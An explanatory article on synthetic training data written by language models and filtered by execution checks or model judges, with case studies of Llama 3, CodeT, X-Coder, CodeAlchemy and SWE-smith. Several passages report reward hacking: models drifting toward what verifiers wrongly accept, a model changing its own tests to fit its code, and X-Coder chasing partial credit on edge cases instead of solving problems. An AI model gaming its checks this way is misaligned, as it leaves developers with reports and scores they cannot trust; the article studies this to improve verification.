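# Training data written by language models and filtered by running code or by panels of model judges

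## How models write training data and how it is filtered

Synthetic training data is text, code or recorded computer work that a language model produces and developers use to train another model or a later version of the same one. Much of what a model produces for this purpose is unusable, including tasks with no solution, programs that crash, and false answers stated as confidently as true ones. Developers therefore check the data before training and keep only what passes.

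A check like this is called a *verifier*, and each model-written item it checks (a task, solution, answer or demonstration) is a *candidate*. A verifier's mistake is either a *false pass*, when it accepts a wrong candidate, or a *false rejection*, when it rejects a correct one. For code, and for many tasks done by agents (models that work through a task over many steps with tools), the verifier runs something and looks at the result, which is called an *execution check*. An essay or a customer conversation has nothing to run, so the verifier combines fixed rules with the verdicts of other models.

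### Why developers use model-written data

Developers have models write training data mostly because human-written data runs out. The shortage is extreme for Verus, a tool that checks mathematical proofs about Rust programs. *Fine-Tuning Qwen3-27B for C-to-Rust Code Translation* (2026) reports that when the VeruSyn dataset appeared, publicly available hand-verified Verus code amounted to well under 200,000 lines and fewer than 1,000 stand-alone tasks. VeruSyn's developers had models write the programs instead, and ended with 6.9 million that the prover accepted. About 1.2 million of those were accepted after a model had read the prover's error report and tried again.

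Other fields have more data, but still not enough. Real records of command-line work are often scarce or proprietary, so *Tmax* (2026) generated 13,565 command-line tasks. *OpenForgeRL* (2026) gives the same reason for synthesising tasks in web browsers and desktop programs. Ordinary coding has plenty of public material, but *SWE-Journey* (2026) points out that relying on it limits variety and risks leakage, where the answers were already in the model's training data. Developers also use model-written data to pass a large model's skill on to a smaller, cheaper one, a practice known as distillation.

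The current form of the method dates from 2022. *Language Models Can Teach Themselves to Program Better* (Haluptzok, Bowers and Kalai, 2022) had a model write programming puzzles with solutions, checked them with a Python interpreter and trained the model on the pairs that passed, which more than doubled its test accuracy. Self-Instruct, from the same year, started with a small set of human-written instructions and prompted a model to write many more.

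### From seed to training set

Most pipelines follow roughly the same steps, starting with a *seed*, existing material that keeps the model from writing the same few tasks repeatedly. In coding, the seed may be a bug report and its fix from a public project, or working code in which a model plants a bug. It may also be a plain-language specification from which the model generates a whole repository. For office work, *Agent-R²* (2026) uses real workflows from the web, along with real files to work on.

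A model writes the task from the seed, then writes the verifier. For code, the verifier is usually a set of unit tests. A *unit test* is a short program that calls one piece of code with a known input and compares the result with the expected one. Suppose the task is to repair a calendar program that rejects 29 February. A *fail-to-pass test* enters that date, so it fails on the old code and must pass after the repair. A *pass-to-pass test* enters 3 March, which already works and must still work after the repair.

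The tests themselves also need checking. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) builds tasks from code changes on GitHub and keeps a verifier only if it rejects the unrepaired code and accepts the repaired code. *IQuest-Q1* (2026) similarly requires the verifier to reject an empty solution and accept the *reference solution*, which the pipeline hides from the model attempting the task. The task, tools, starting state and verifier together make up an *environment*, usually packed into a container so that every attempt begins from the same state.

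Next a model attempts the task, generally more than once. In *Increasing LLM Coding Capabilities through Diverse Synthetic Coding Tasks* (2025), the model wrote three pairs of solution and tests for each task. The pipeline kept the first solution that passed all its tests and discarded the task if none did, so that one failed attempt would not eliminate a good task. All this code runs in a *sandbox*, an isolated container with strict limits on running time, memory and outside connections, because nobody has read it and some of it will loop forever. When the model acts as an agent, the pipeline stores the whole *trajectory*, meaning the reasoning, tool calls, results and final answer.

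Filtering usually involves more than one check. *SKT* (2026) first applies rules that check, for example, whether all the parts of a task are present and whether its file paths exist. Such rules can't establish that a task makes sense, so a *judge*, a language model instructed to grade or compare outputs, then reads the task for missing information and for hints that give the answer away. *FACET* (2026) started from 7,852 seeds and produced working environments for 7,504 of them. Of the 7,446 tasks that entered validation, only 2,856 were valid at the first try. Automatic repair fixed another 3,222, so more than half of the final 6,078 tasks had failed their first check. Repair saves tasks that would otherwise be discarded, but it also gives each bad task a second chance to pass validation by mistake.

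*Agent World Model in the Wild* (2026) tested its filtering gates by rebuilding a training set for computer-use agents with one gate missing at a time and training the same small model on each version. Removing any one gate lowered scores by 2.6 to 9.3 points on average. One of the most important gates checks that the starting state does not already satisfy the task. Without it, the score on tasks like those in training fell from 21.6 to 3.1.

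The last steps are removing duplicates and training. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) explain in *Agentic Large Language Models* that pipelines usually compare embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning) and drop items whose embeddings are too close together. *EvoSyn* (2025) removes duplicates earlier, before any model solves the problems, to avoid generating the same solution twice.

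### Two uses of one verifier

A developer can use the finished verifier in two ways. In *supervised fine-tuning*, the verifier selects the examples that a model learns to imitate. In *reinforcement learning*, the verifier scores each of the model's own attempts, and training raises the probability of those that score well.

*Synthesizing Executable Specifications to Improve AI Programming Agents* (Jain, 2026) reports on two projects that used tests to train models. R2E-Gym used tests to filter trajectories for fine-tuning. The resulting model solved 34.4% of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports, which was 13.8 percentage points more than a model of the same size trained on SWE-Gym, an earlier task collection. DeepSWE used the test suite as the only reward in reinforcement learning, and its model solved 42.2%. Because these were separate projects, the difference between their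 scores does not measure how much reinforcement learning adds.

A widely used form of reinforcement learning, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares attempts at the same task with one another. The model makes a group of attempts, the verifier gives each a score $r_i$ of 1 or 0, and the training signal for attempt $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}.$$

If two attempts out of eight pass, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each passing attempt gets +1.73 and each failing one −0.58. If all eight pass, or all eight fail, every signal is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. (In practice a tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero.)

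A verifier's mistakes have different effects in fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. In fine-tuning, a false rejection discards a good example, and a false pass gives the model a bad example to imitate. In reinforcement learning, a false rejection does more damage because it pushes the model away from correct behaviour. The model also changes throughout reinforcement learning and can drift towards whatever the verifier wrongly accepts, which is called reward hacking.

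### How pure is the filtered set?

The quality of a filtered set depends on the verifier and, just as much, on what goes into it. Let $p$ be the share of candidates that are right, $a$ the probability that a right one passes, and $b$ the probability that a wrong one does. Of $N$ candidates, $pN$ are right and $paN$ of those pass; $(1-p)N$ are wrong and $(1-p)bN$ of those pass. The share of right candidates among those that passed, the purity of the set, is therefore

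$$\text{purity} = \frac{pa}{pa + (1-p)b}.$$

Take a verifier that looks excellent, with $a = 0.95$ and $b = 0.05$, and feed it 10,000 candidates:

| Right before filtering | Right ones kept | Wrong ones kept | Right after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,750 | 250 | 95% |
| 20% | 1,900 | 400 | 83% |
| 5% | 475 | 475 | 50% |
| 2% | 190 | 490 | 28% |

The verifier is the same in every row. It yields a decent training set on tasks that the model gets right one time in five, but on tasks that the model gets right one time in fifty, most of what the verifier accepts is wrong. This is a problem because developers most want data from hard tasks.

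With $p = 0.02$, a developer can raise purity more by lowering $b$, the rate at which the verifier accepts wrong answers, than by raising $a$. A verifier that never refused a right answer ($a = 1$) would lift purity only from 28% to 29%. Getting back to 83% would require cutting $b$ from 5% to about 0.4%. The filter multiplies the odds that a candidate is right by $a/b$, so the verifier affects purity only through that ratio.

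Real verifiers are often worse than the example. *VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) had 19 models write verifiers for 222 tasks and tested them on 4,993 hidden cases, which included right solutions, wrong solutions and deliberate attacks. Depending on the model that wrote them, the verifiers accepted between 21% and 70% of right solutions and between about 4% and 21% of wrong ones. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the best overall score, with $a = 0.67$ and $b = 0.05$. With its unrounded figures, the formula gives a purity of 76% at $p = 0.2$ and 20% at $p = 0.02$. These purities are rough, because the wrong solutions a model produces in practice may be easier or harder to catch than those in the benchmark. In the records that Yin and colleagues analysed, around nine in ten false rejections came from verifiers that accepted no solution to their task, so a low $a$ mostly means that whole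 tasks disappear from the training set while others remain intact.

There is evidence that $a$ and $b$ change as tasks get harder, although the formula assumes they are constant. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, cites a verifier that worked without a reference answer and rejected 49% of correct responses on the hardest quarter of problems, against 0.6% on the easiest. The verifier caught 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a strong one.

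In *Mining or Synthesis?*, Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026) grouped maths problems by how many attempts a model needed before the verifier accepted an answer, then had human experts re-mark a sample of the accepted answers. The experts found that 28% of the answers were wrong for problems that took two attempts, 35% for three or four, and 49% for five to eight. Two model judges marked the same answers and found only 24% and 13% wrong in the five-to-eight group, so a developer who audited that group with either judge would have missed at least half of the wrong answers.

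The formula fits code less well. In *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) collected patches (proposed code changes) that had passed the tests of SWE-Gym tasks, and counted a patch as wrong only if two models judged it wrong and a script demonstrated the fault. By that strict rule, 26% were false passes. With a fixed $b$ of 0.05, the formula predicts about 37% on tasks where one attempt in eight passes and under 1% where seven in eight do. The measured share was between 19% and 36% at every pass count. This is probably because each coding task has its own tests, and therefore its own $b$, and a task with loose tests looks easy because wrong patches pass.

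In reinforcement learning, right attempts receive an average reward of $a$ and wrong ones $b$. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, so the signal depends on the difference $a - b$, not on their ratio. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) concludes that noise mostly slows learning down if the difference is positive, and that more computing power will not help if it is zero or negative. Filtering and reinforcement learning can therefore favour different verifiers. In *VerifierBench*, GPT-6 Astra has a higher $a - b$ than GPT-5.6 Terra (0.62 against 0.53), but Terra accepts so few wrong solutions that its filtered set would be slightly purer.

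Models tolerate a lot of random error in their rewards. Gupta and Joshi cite a run in which researchers flipped the rewards on 40% of the questions and the model still reached 72% on a maths benchmark, against 76% with clean rewards. Errors with a pattern can do more damage, and *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) warns that overall error rates do not capture them. In one of its arithmetic experiments, the verifier wrongly rewarded answers that contained the word "python", and accuracy ended at 0.6% instead of 86%.

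### Selection by pass rate

A model trained with GRPO learns nothing from a task it always or never solves, so many developers drop such tasks before training. *ProgAgent* (2026) ran a model eight times on each task at each of four sizes, and kept a task only if its pass rate was above zero and below 0.8 at every size. That left 215 of 250 tasks. *Tmax* skips this step because its training procedure discards groups of attempts that all score the same.

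A pass rate depends on both the task and its verifier, so a task can score zero because it is hard or because it is broken. To separate the two cases, Zhang and colleagues used two families of models to examine each fail-to-pass test in SWE-Gym for requirements missing from the task description. They counted a suspected flaw only if the tests rejected an actual alternative fix. A test rejected correct fixes in 74% of the tasks that the base model never solved, compared with 20% of those it sometimes solved.

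The filter removes the worst category, the never-solved tasks, but these were doing almost no harm because a group of attempts with equal scores produces no training signal. The filter keeps all the flawed tasks that the model sometimes solves, and these do affect training. They supplied 19.5% of the groups with a signal in the unfiltered set and 19.9% in the filtered set.

The filter can keep a broken task and drop a sound one. If a model passes an easy task with fair tests in all eight attempts, the filter drops the task. If the tests also make an arbitrary demand, the model might pass only two of the eight, and the filter keeps the task. Zhang and colleagues found a similar case in pandas, a data-analysis library. The task asked for a warning about an outdated feature without specifying the wording, but the hidden test required the original developers' exact sentence. In one group of eight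 attempts, every patch added a warning. The two that used that sentence passed, and four others failed only because their wording differed, so training rewarded a lucky guess.

They then trained a 9-billion-parameter model on matched sets of 512 tasks, with three runs per set. Averaged over two benchmarks, the model improved on its untrained score by 1.4 points with the original tasks, 0.9 with the tasks selected by the pass-rate filter, and 3.9 with the audited tasks. The difference between 1.4 and 0.9 is well within the noise. The advantage of the audited set is better supported, since every run on it gained more than every run on the original tasks, but it comes from one small model and one task collection.

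Other collections have the same problem among tasks with the lowest pass rates. The Qwen Team found a much larger share of poor tasks among those that its model never solved. Lue Chee Lip, Moraski and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?*, examined 125 benchmark tasks that no agent had solved without cheating, and could confirm only 78 as sound. Of the other 47, 14 had a reference solution that failed the task's own verifier, eight suffered mainly from infrastructure faults, four could be passed only by cheating, and 21 had too little evidence that any solution worked. On one task, all 18 attempts had crashed before the agent did anything of substance. A developer who selects hard tasks by their low pass rates will therefore collect many faulty or unverified ones.

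### Repeatable is not the same as right

An execution check is attractive partly because it is *deterministic*, meaning the same candidate gets the same verdict every time. That makes results reproducible and faults easier to trace, but a check can still be consistently wrong. Gupta and Joshi cite a maths checker that accepts answers off by one whenever the right answer is 10,000 or more. Yin and colleagues had to discard 35 tasks from one benchmark because the program that read the test results counted skipped tests as passed.

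*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), a benchmark of long chains of coding tasks, shows that a test can give consistent verdicts and still be flawed. It dropped four chains because the verdict changed between runs of an identical setup. It dropped fourteen more whose verdicts were stable, because a hidden test assumed one particular way of doing the earlier work. A model failed the test when it built on its own earlier code and passed when it built on the human version.

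The usual admission check, that the reference solution passes and an empty one fails, can miss a faulty verifier. It tests only two candidates, so the developer learns little about how the verifier treats other correct solutions or subtly wrong ones. Tests that a model writes for its own verifier tend to miss the same cases the verifier does. In one *VerifierBench* task about a credit-card customer, GPT-6 Astra wrote a list of permitted actions that omitted a harmless look-up the task allowed. Its own trial solution did not use the look-up either, so the omission went unnoticed, and the finished verifier rejected all nine correct solutions. *Test-Driven Approaches to Software Engineering with Large Language Models* (Liang, Gan and colleagues, 2026) observes that several candidates may share one misconception, so agreement among them is also weak evidence that they are correct.

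Still, someone can prove a bad test wrong by running a counterexample, which isn't possible with a condolence letter or a strategy memo. Fixed rules can check little more than whether the memo has the right length and mentions the budget. Van Duijn and colleagues note that for subjective work a trusted reference or checker may not exist. A developer could fix a judge's settings so that it always gives the same verdict on the same text, but that verdict would still be an opinion.

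Developers try to make the judge's opinion more reliable in several ways. A *rubric* divides quality into written criteria that the judge applies one by one. For example, the Qwen Team's rubric for web pages covers function, visual quality, layout and ease of use. In *Agent-R²*, a judge scores images of finished office documents against a rubric and a reference, and that score becomes the reward in reinforcement learning. Developers also train or calibrate a *reward model* to predict which outputs people prefer, and use its prediction as a score. Some pipelines combine votes from several judges. The Qwen Team notes that tests take few resources to run and are fairly hard to fool, but check only a small part of what people want. Judges cover more of it but become easier to exploit as the model in training gets stronger. Human experts avoid both problems, but developers can't hire enough of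 them to grade every attempt in a training run.

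## Llama 3 and X-Coder: problems, solutions and tests all written by models

Meta trained the Llama 3 language models partly on code that its own models had written, run and corrected. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (July 2024) describes models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters and reports more than 2.7 million synthetic coding examples for supervised fine-tuning. For about a million of those examples, a model wrote the problem, the solution and the tests.

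To get varied problems, Meta sampled random snippets of existing code and prompted Llama 3 to write a programming problem inspired by each. Llama 3 then solved the problem in a given language and explained its reasoning in comments. A parser and a linter (which checks code for faults without running it) caught syntax errors and variables used before they had a value. Next, Llama 3 wrote unit tests for its own solution, which the pipeline ran in a container.

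If a solution failed at any step, the model received the problem, the faulty code and the error output, and tried again. About 20% of solutions were wrong at first but passed after correction. Meta kept only the dialogues whose final solution passed every check, and used each improved model to write the next round of data.

Meta added the execution check because training its largest model, the 405-billion-parameter one, on its own unchecked output didn't help and could even make it worse. The two smaller models improved a lot when they trained on a larger model's output.

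Running code is little help in judging explanations or documentation. For these, Meta had Llama 3 describe some code, rebuild the code from the description alone, and grade how closely the result matched the original. This method, known as backtranslation, produced about 1.2 million examples. For ordinary answers that mixed prose with code, Meta used earlier versions of Llama 3 as judges and kept only answers with full marks for correctness and style. Benchmark scores fell at first because the filter mostly removed answers to hard prompts. Meta recovered the loss by revising answers to some of the hardest prompts until the judges accepted them.

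### When the same model writes the solution and the tests

A passing test is weak evidence that a solution is correct if the same model wrote both. Suppose a model treats every year divisible by four as a leap year. Its calendar program accepts 29 February 1900, a date that never existed, and passes the model's unit test because the test also counts that date as valid.

In Llama 3's pipeline, when a solution failed a test, the model could either correct the code or change the test to fit the code. Changing the test is sometimes right, since models write many wrong tests, but it also makes it easier for a wrong solution to pass. Meta acknowledged that its checks only approximate correctness.

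A partial remedy already existed. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *CodeT*, had a model write many solutions and many tests separately, then ran every solution on every test. They put solutions that passed exactly the same tests into one group, and scored each group by multiplying the number of solutions by the number of tests they passed:

$$f(S) = |S_x|\,|S_y|.$$

The method returns any solution from the highest-scoring group. Chen and colleagues explain it using the problem of squaring a number. The table keeps their pattern of passes and failures, but its programs and tests were added for illustration.

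| Program | f(3) = 9 | f(2) = 4 | f(0) = 0 | f(3) = 6 | f(1) = 2 | Group score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| n × n | pass | pass | pass | fail | fail | 2 × 3 = 6 |
| n to the power 2 | pass | pass | pass | fail | fail | (same group) |
| n + n | fail | pass | pass | pass | pass | 1 × 4 = 4 |

The doubling program passes more tests than the squaring programs because two of the tests contain the same error as the program. Squaring still wins because two solutions agree on it. If there were one more doubling program, the doubling group would score 2 × 4 = 8 and win.

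The method therefore assumes that wrong solutions are usually wrong in different ways. On HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems, it raised the score of OpenAI's code-davinci-002 from 47.0% to 65.8%. On the much harder CodeContests, the score rose only from 0.7% to 2.1%.

With a weaker OpenAI model, 53 of the 164 HumanEval problems had a correct solution among the candidates outside the top group. One of these problems was to sort a list in an order that depended on "sum(first index value, last index value)". Three programs correctly added the first and last values and passed 158 tests, for a score of 474 (3 × 158). Four programs added up the whole list and passed only 138 tests, but became the top group with a score of 552 (4 × 138).

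Tests from a different model can help. CodeGen, an open model, scored 36.7% on HumanEval with its own tests and 47.7% with code-davinci-002's. But code-davinci-002 also wrote better tests, so the result doesn't show how much of the gain came from independence alone.

The idea *CodeT* used to choose among answers to a user's question can also filter training data. *Consistency Meets Verification* (2026) uses it to filter generated tests by cross-checking them against a set of candidate solutions.

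### How X-Coder's tasks are made

*X-Coder* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) used agreement by execution to train models for competitive programming, where programs must solve algorithmic puzzles within time and memory limits. Its pipeline, SynthSmith, used models to write every training task, solution and test.

The pipeline begins with a pool of programming concepts, or features, that GPT-4o extracted from 10,000 examples in TACO, a collection of real contest problems. GPT-4o then added related features, such as bubble sort alongside quicksort, and more advanced ones, such as Fenwick trees (a structure for updating running totals) under prefix sums. This increased the number of algorithm features from 27,400 to 176,914.

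When a single prompt asked a model to choose features and write a task, the model tended to choose few features and write an easy task. SynthSmith therefore uses two steps. In the first, a model notes what each feature could be used for, selects a compatible set and sketches how to combine them. In the second, it writes the story, the input format, the limits and the examples, without hints about the solution. Wu and colleagues trained a model on 32,000 tasks from each method and tested it on version 5 of LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of contest problems. The model scored 40.1% when trained on the two-step tasks, compared with 34.8% on the one-step tasks.

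One of the published tasks combines route-finding, network flow and two other techniques in a story about city traffic, and its worked example contradicts its rules. Under the rules, vehicles follow the fastest available route, which takes 3 units of time in the example, but the explanation starts with a route that takes 4. Following the rules as written gives 14 for the first query, but the printed answer is 11.

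For each task, a model next produces test inputs without expected outputs. It either lists the inputs directly or writes a program that generates them with CYaRon, a library for making contest data. On existing contest problems, known correct solutions passed 87.9% of the tests made with CYaRon and 77.4% of those the model listed directly.

### Voting on the expected outputs

The expected outputs come from a vote. DeepSeek-R1 and a large Qwen3 model write several solutions to each task, and the pipeline runs all $m$ of them on each input $x_i$. The most common output becomes the expected one:

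$$\hat{y}_i = \arg\max_y \sum_{j=1}^{m} \mathbb{1}\left[A^j(x_i) = y\right],$$

where $A^j(x_i)$ is the output of solution $j$.

The pipeline then picks one solution for fine-tuning. It splits the tests in half and, in one half, gives extra weight to harder tests, such as boundary cases and very large inputs. The solution with the highest weighted score must also do well on the other half, where all tests count equally. This can catch a solution that did well on the first half by luck, but not a shared misreading of the problem, because the expected outputs in both halves come from the same vote.

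Finally, GPT-5 attempts each task, and the pipeline drops the roughly 36.9% of tasks on which the model passes no test. Wu and colleagues reason that such tasks are probably ambiguous or incomplete, although some may just be very hard.

X-Coder measured the vote's accuracy on 500 real TACO problems with known answers. The vote gave the right output 94.4% of the time with four DeepSeek-R1 solutions per problem, 94.7% with eight and 95.1% with sixteen. On problems from the contest site CodeChef, accuracy was 92.8% at all three sizes. If the solutions made independent mistakes, quadrupling the number of votes should have removed far more of the errors, so most of the remaining errors seem to be ones that the solutions share.

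On the same 500 problems, 85% of the selected solutions passed every true test. The January version of the paper gave an error rate of 7.85%, which is the average share of tests that each solution failed.

People checked a random sample of 150 synthetic tasks and found 90.0% of the tasks well defined, 87.3% of the selected solutions correct and 87.3% of the test outputs correct. The January version reports that the selected solution passed every voted test on only 24% of tasks, while GPT-5's first attempt did so on 67%. Since GPT-5 hadn't voted, its agreement with the tests suggests that the expected outputs were often right and the selected solution was wrong or too slow. This is hard to reconcile with 87.3% of selected solutions being correct, unless later filtering removed many of the bad ones.

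### What X-Coder gained

Wu and colleagues fine-tuned two Qwen2.5-Coder models on 200,000 tasks with one solution each, then applied reinforcement learning with the synthetic tests. The table gives LiveCodeBench scores in percent. The starting scores may come from different test settings, but that would not explain gains this large.

| Model and stage | Version 5 | Version 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 7B, before training | 17.5 | 21.7 |
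| 7B, after fine-tuning | 60.3 | 53.5 |
| 7B, after reinforcement learning | 62.9 | 55.8 |
| 14B, before training | 24.0 | 23.4 |
| 14B, after fine-tuning | 64.2 | 59.1 |
| 14B, after reinforcement learning | 67.5 | 63.4 |

Nearly all of the gain came from fine-tuning, where the models imitated the long reasoning of much larger ones. When trained on short reasoning for the same 200,000 tasks, the 7B model scored 43.1% on version 5, compared with 60.3% with long reasoning. The choice of tasks also mattered, since when DeepSeek-R1 solved 64,000 tasks from SynthSmith and 64,000 from EpiCoder, an earlier synthetic collection for general programming, the model trained on the SynthSmith set scored 21 points higher.

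Adding tasks helped more than adding solutions per task. Scores rose from 43.7% with 32,000 tasks to 62.7% with 200,000. With the number of examples fixed at 64,000, training on one solution to each of 64,000 tasks worked better than four to each of 16,000, which worked better than eight to each of 8,000. With the amount of text matched, training on 25,000 synthetic tasks with eight solutions each gave slightly lower scores overall than training on OpenCodeReasoning, a large dataset built on real contest problems, but higher scores on medium and hard problems.

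Verification also helped. A model trained on selected solutions to 64,000 tasks clearly outperformed one trained on unselected solutions to the same tasks. But verification takes a lot of compute, since 200,000 tasks require 1.6 million long solutions and 24 million test runs.

During reinforcement learning, the reward was the fraction of tests a program passed, so partly correct programs received some reward. Wu and colleagues found that training still worked with imperfect tests. Late in training, however, the model began to target edge cases for partial credit instead of solving the problem.

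The claim that X-Coder needs no real tasks applies only to its final stages of training. The features came from real problems, and both the starting models and the teachers had probably been trained on many more. In one failed attempt, X-Coder stopped reasoning and began to translate what it presented as a known C++ contest submission. Developers aiming for top contest results still use curated problems. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026) describes a system built for the 2026 International Olympiad in Informatics that combines a large curated problem set with synthetic reasoning and execution-based rewards.

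### Tests aimed at actual mistakes

A model writes X-Coder's test inputs from the task description, so it has to predict where solutions will go wrong. In *EvolveCoder*, Ruan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) instead gave the test-writing model actual attempts at the task, along with their results.

GPT-4.1-mini rewrote existing problems from five public collections into harder ones, with about 20 tests each. Eight models then wrote eight solutions each, giving 64 per problem. The test-writing model looked at the two most successful solutions and three that disagreed strongly with one another, and wrote tests for cases that the existing tests missed. It also looked at five solutions with nearly the same results on the existing tests, and wrote tests that at least one of the five had to pass and at least one had to fail.

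After three rounds, the average number of tests per problem rose from 10.8 to 35.0, and the share of sampled solutions that passed all the tests fell from 43.8% to 31.2%.

Ruan and colleagues then trained Qwen3-4B by reinforcement learning on the tests from each round. Its average benchmark score was 44.8 before training, 46.6 after training on the initial tests and 49.0 after training on the final ones. More than half of the 4.2-point gain came with the later rounds, although those rounds also had about 15% more problems.

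A falling pass rate can mean that the tests catch more wrong solutions or that more of the tests are wrong. In the purity formula, better tests lower $b$, but wrong tests lower $a$ as well. Ruan and colleagues accept that the pass rate alone doesn't settle this, and point to the training gains. They also drop any test that fewer than 10% of the solutions pass, since it is probably wrong. With 64 solutions, this rule still keeps a wrong test if at least seven solutions share its mistake, and it risks dropping some of the most demanding valid tests, because six or fewer solutions may pass them.

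*Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping* (2026) also builds tests from faulty programs. An existing collection had roughly 100 tests per problem, many of them too similar. The paper replaces these with about 200 tests per problem that are more varied.

### Problems that adjust to the solver

A pipeline can avoid voting if the task is to reproduce a particular function. In *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data*, Sancaktar, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a teacher model write a function, a description of it and a set of inputs, then ran the function to get the outputs. A student model is given the description and some of the input–output pairs, and must write a program that gives the right output for every input, including the hidden ones. The expected outputs are correct by definition because the function defines the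 task. The description can still be misleading, and the visible examples only partly make up for that.

The teacher also adjusts the difficulty. The student attempts each problem 32 times, and the teacher sees the pass rate along with examples of successful and failed attempts. The teacher makes the next version harder if the pass rate is above 65%, and easier if it is zero. In one example, the teacher asked how many combinations of dice, each showing two to six, add up to a given total. The student solved this in seven of eight attempts. The teacher then limited the number of dice, and the student solved the new version in only two of eight attempts.

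Six turns of this produce a family of related problems. The easier versions matter because a model trained with GRPO learns nothing from a problem it never solves, and real collections often lack easier versions of their hard problems. Training on easy problems first isn't enough, because the model's attempts become less varied during reinforcement learning and it may explore too little by the time it reaches the hard ones.

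Adding more real problems alone helped little, as Qwen3-8B levelled off early whether it trained on 25,000 or 81,000 of them. Adding 20,000 synthetic problems to the 25,000 real ones improved coding scores for three models without extra training steps, and the mix also outperformed the 81,000 real problems on most LiveCodeBench measures. Synthetic problems seeded with random open-source code worked better than those seeded with solutions to the real problems. Sancaktar and colleagues attribute this to greater diversity, which is consistent with X-Coder's finding that new tasks help more than extra solutions.

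### CodeAlchemy: a corpus that is mostly never run

IBM took a different approach for pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text before any fine-tuning. In *CodeAlchemy*, Gupta, Prasad and Panda (2026) had models turn public code files into more than 500 billion new tokens (short pieces of text), plus 350 billion tokens of reasoning. Only two of its five parts depend on running code, and together they make up about 4% of the 500 billion.

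| Part | Contents | Tokens | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeEnhance | Low-quality files, rewritten | 112 billion | A model scored a sample |
| CodeQA | Programming problems with answers | 13 billion | Execution, which removed about 28% |
| CodeDev | Developers' requests with answers | 207 billion | A model scored the requests |
| CodeDialogue | Longer conversations | 150 billion | Started from harder CodeDev items |
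| CodeTrace | Programs with records of their execution | 7.4 billion | Three runs each; about 75% removed |

For CodeDev, gpt-oss-20b wrote the requests, answered them and scored them. Filtering by score reduced 265 million pairs to 62 million, but the scores were based on the validity, difficulty and training value of the requests, so a good request with a wrong answer could pass. CodeTrace's filter is much more reliable, since it keeps a program only if three runs produce the same record. Repeatability is enough here because the model has to learn what the program did, which the record shows.

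Running everything would be difficult at this scale, and impossible for requests such as explaining a file. The unchecked material still appears useful. IBM Research's *IBM open sources CodeAlchemy, a massive synthetic dataset of high-quality code* reports that a 3-billion-parameter model learned more from 100 billion tokens of synthetic code than from 600 billion tokens of real code. The comparison doesn't show how much better the synthetic code would have been if IBM had run more of it.

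Uniformity caused a more visible problem than wrong answers did. When Gupta and colleagues trained a model only on rewritten files, it scored 40.9% on HumanEval, compared with 28.7% for training on raw code. But on MBPP, another set of short Python problems, it scored 5.6%, compared with 58.7% for raw code. They attribute the low MBPP score to the rewritten code's standardised style. Training on an equal mix of raw and rewritten files raised the score to 60.3%. IBM Research also found that a 4-billion-parameter model generally produced better training data than a 20-billion-parameter one when rewriting code, apparently because its output was more varied.

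## CodeMidas: coding tasks built from working software

When models write a problem, its solutions and its tests, as in X-Coder, the expected outputs are only what the models agree on. Zhu, Gandhi and Neubig (2025), in *Training Versatile Coding Agents in Synthetic Environments*, extended this approach from single problems to whole projects. A model proposes a piece of software and divides it into tasks, one agent writes the tests, and another writes the code. The tests still miss any misunderstanding that they share with the code. They were also so strict about details that the coding agent would rarely have passed without seeing them, so Zhu and colleagues let it read them.

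A pipeline can run existing software to find out what it does, without relying on a model's prediction. For example, it can run a calendar program that people already use to see what happens on 29 February. CodeMidas, a pipeline from the Chinese company Xiaomi, deletes a working feature from a program and has an agent write it again. Two older methods also start from working software, but they depend on tests that people have already written.

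### Inserting bugs and replaying commits

For *SWE-smith*, Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2025) took Python projects whose tests mostly passed and broke them on purpose. Their pipeline keeps a bug only if it makes at least one passing test fail. That test becomes the fail-to-pass test, and the original code is the reference solution. A model then writes a bug report. The pipeline produced 50,137 tasks from 128 projects for $1,360, which includes the cost of bug reports for about 10,000 of the tasks.

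Yang and colleagues compared several ways of making bugs. For each method, they trained a small model on 507 successful trajectories and tested it on SWE-bench Verified.

| Source of the bug | Candidates that broke a test | Median lines changed | Score after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model inserts a bug on request | 56.0% | 3 | 5.7% |
| A model rewrites a function from its description | 35.0% | 24 | 8.8% |
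| A script alters the code at random | 40.2% | 5 | 8.6% |
| A model undoes a past change | 33.8% | 14 | 9.2% |

Requested bugs broke tests most often but made the worst training data. The other three scores are too close to rank. Bug size doesn't seem to explain the difference, because the script's bugs were nearly as small as the requested ones.

The wording of the bug report also affected how often the trained model tried to reproduce the bug. It did so in 127 of 500 benchmark tasks when the report contained the failing test, and in 379 when a model had written an ordinary report. Training on a larger set of 5,016 trajectories from Claude 3.7 Sonnet raised a 32-billion-parameter model's score on the same benchmark from 6.8% to 40.2%.

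*SWE-at-Scale* (2026) aims to produce more natural bugs. It reverses real bug fixes to get pairs of correct and faulty code, then trains a model on these pairs to insert similar bugs elsewhere. Bugs from its two versions did modestly better than chance, winning 55.9% and 61.2% of comparisons of which bug was more likely to occur in real development.

The other older method uses commits, the recorded changes in a project's history. In the *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) from Poolside, a developer of coding models, each task's problem statement, starting code and hidden tests come from one commit, and the change itself is the reference solution. Poolside started with about 236,000 commits and kept between 30,000 and 60,000. It required the reference solution to pass the tests and an empty solution to fail them. It also filtered by the project's popularity and code quality, and sometimes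 kept only one task per project, so the drop doesn't measure how many commits had bad tests.

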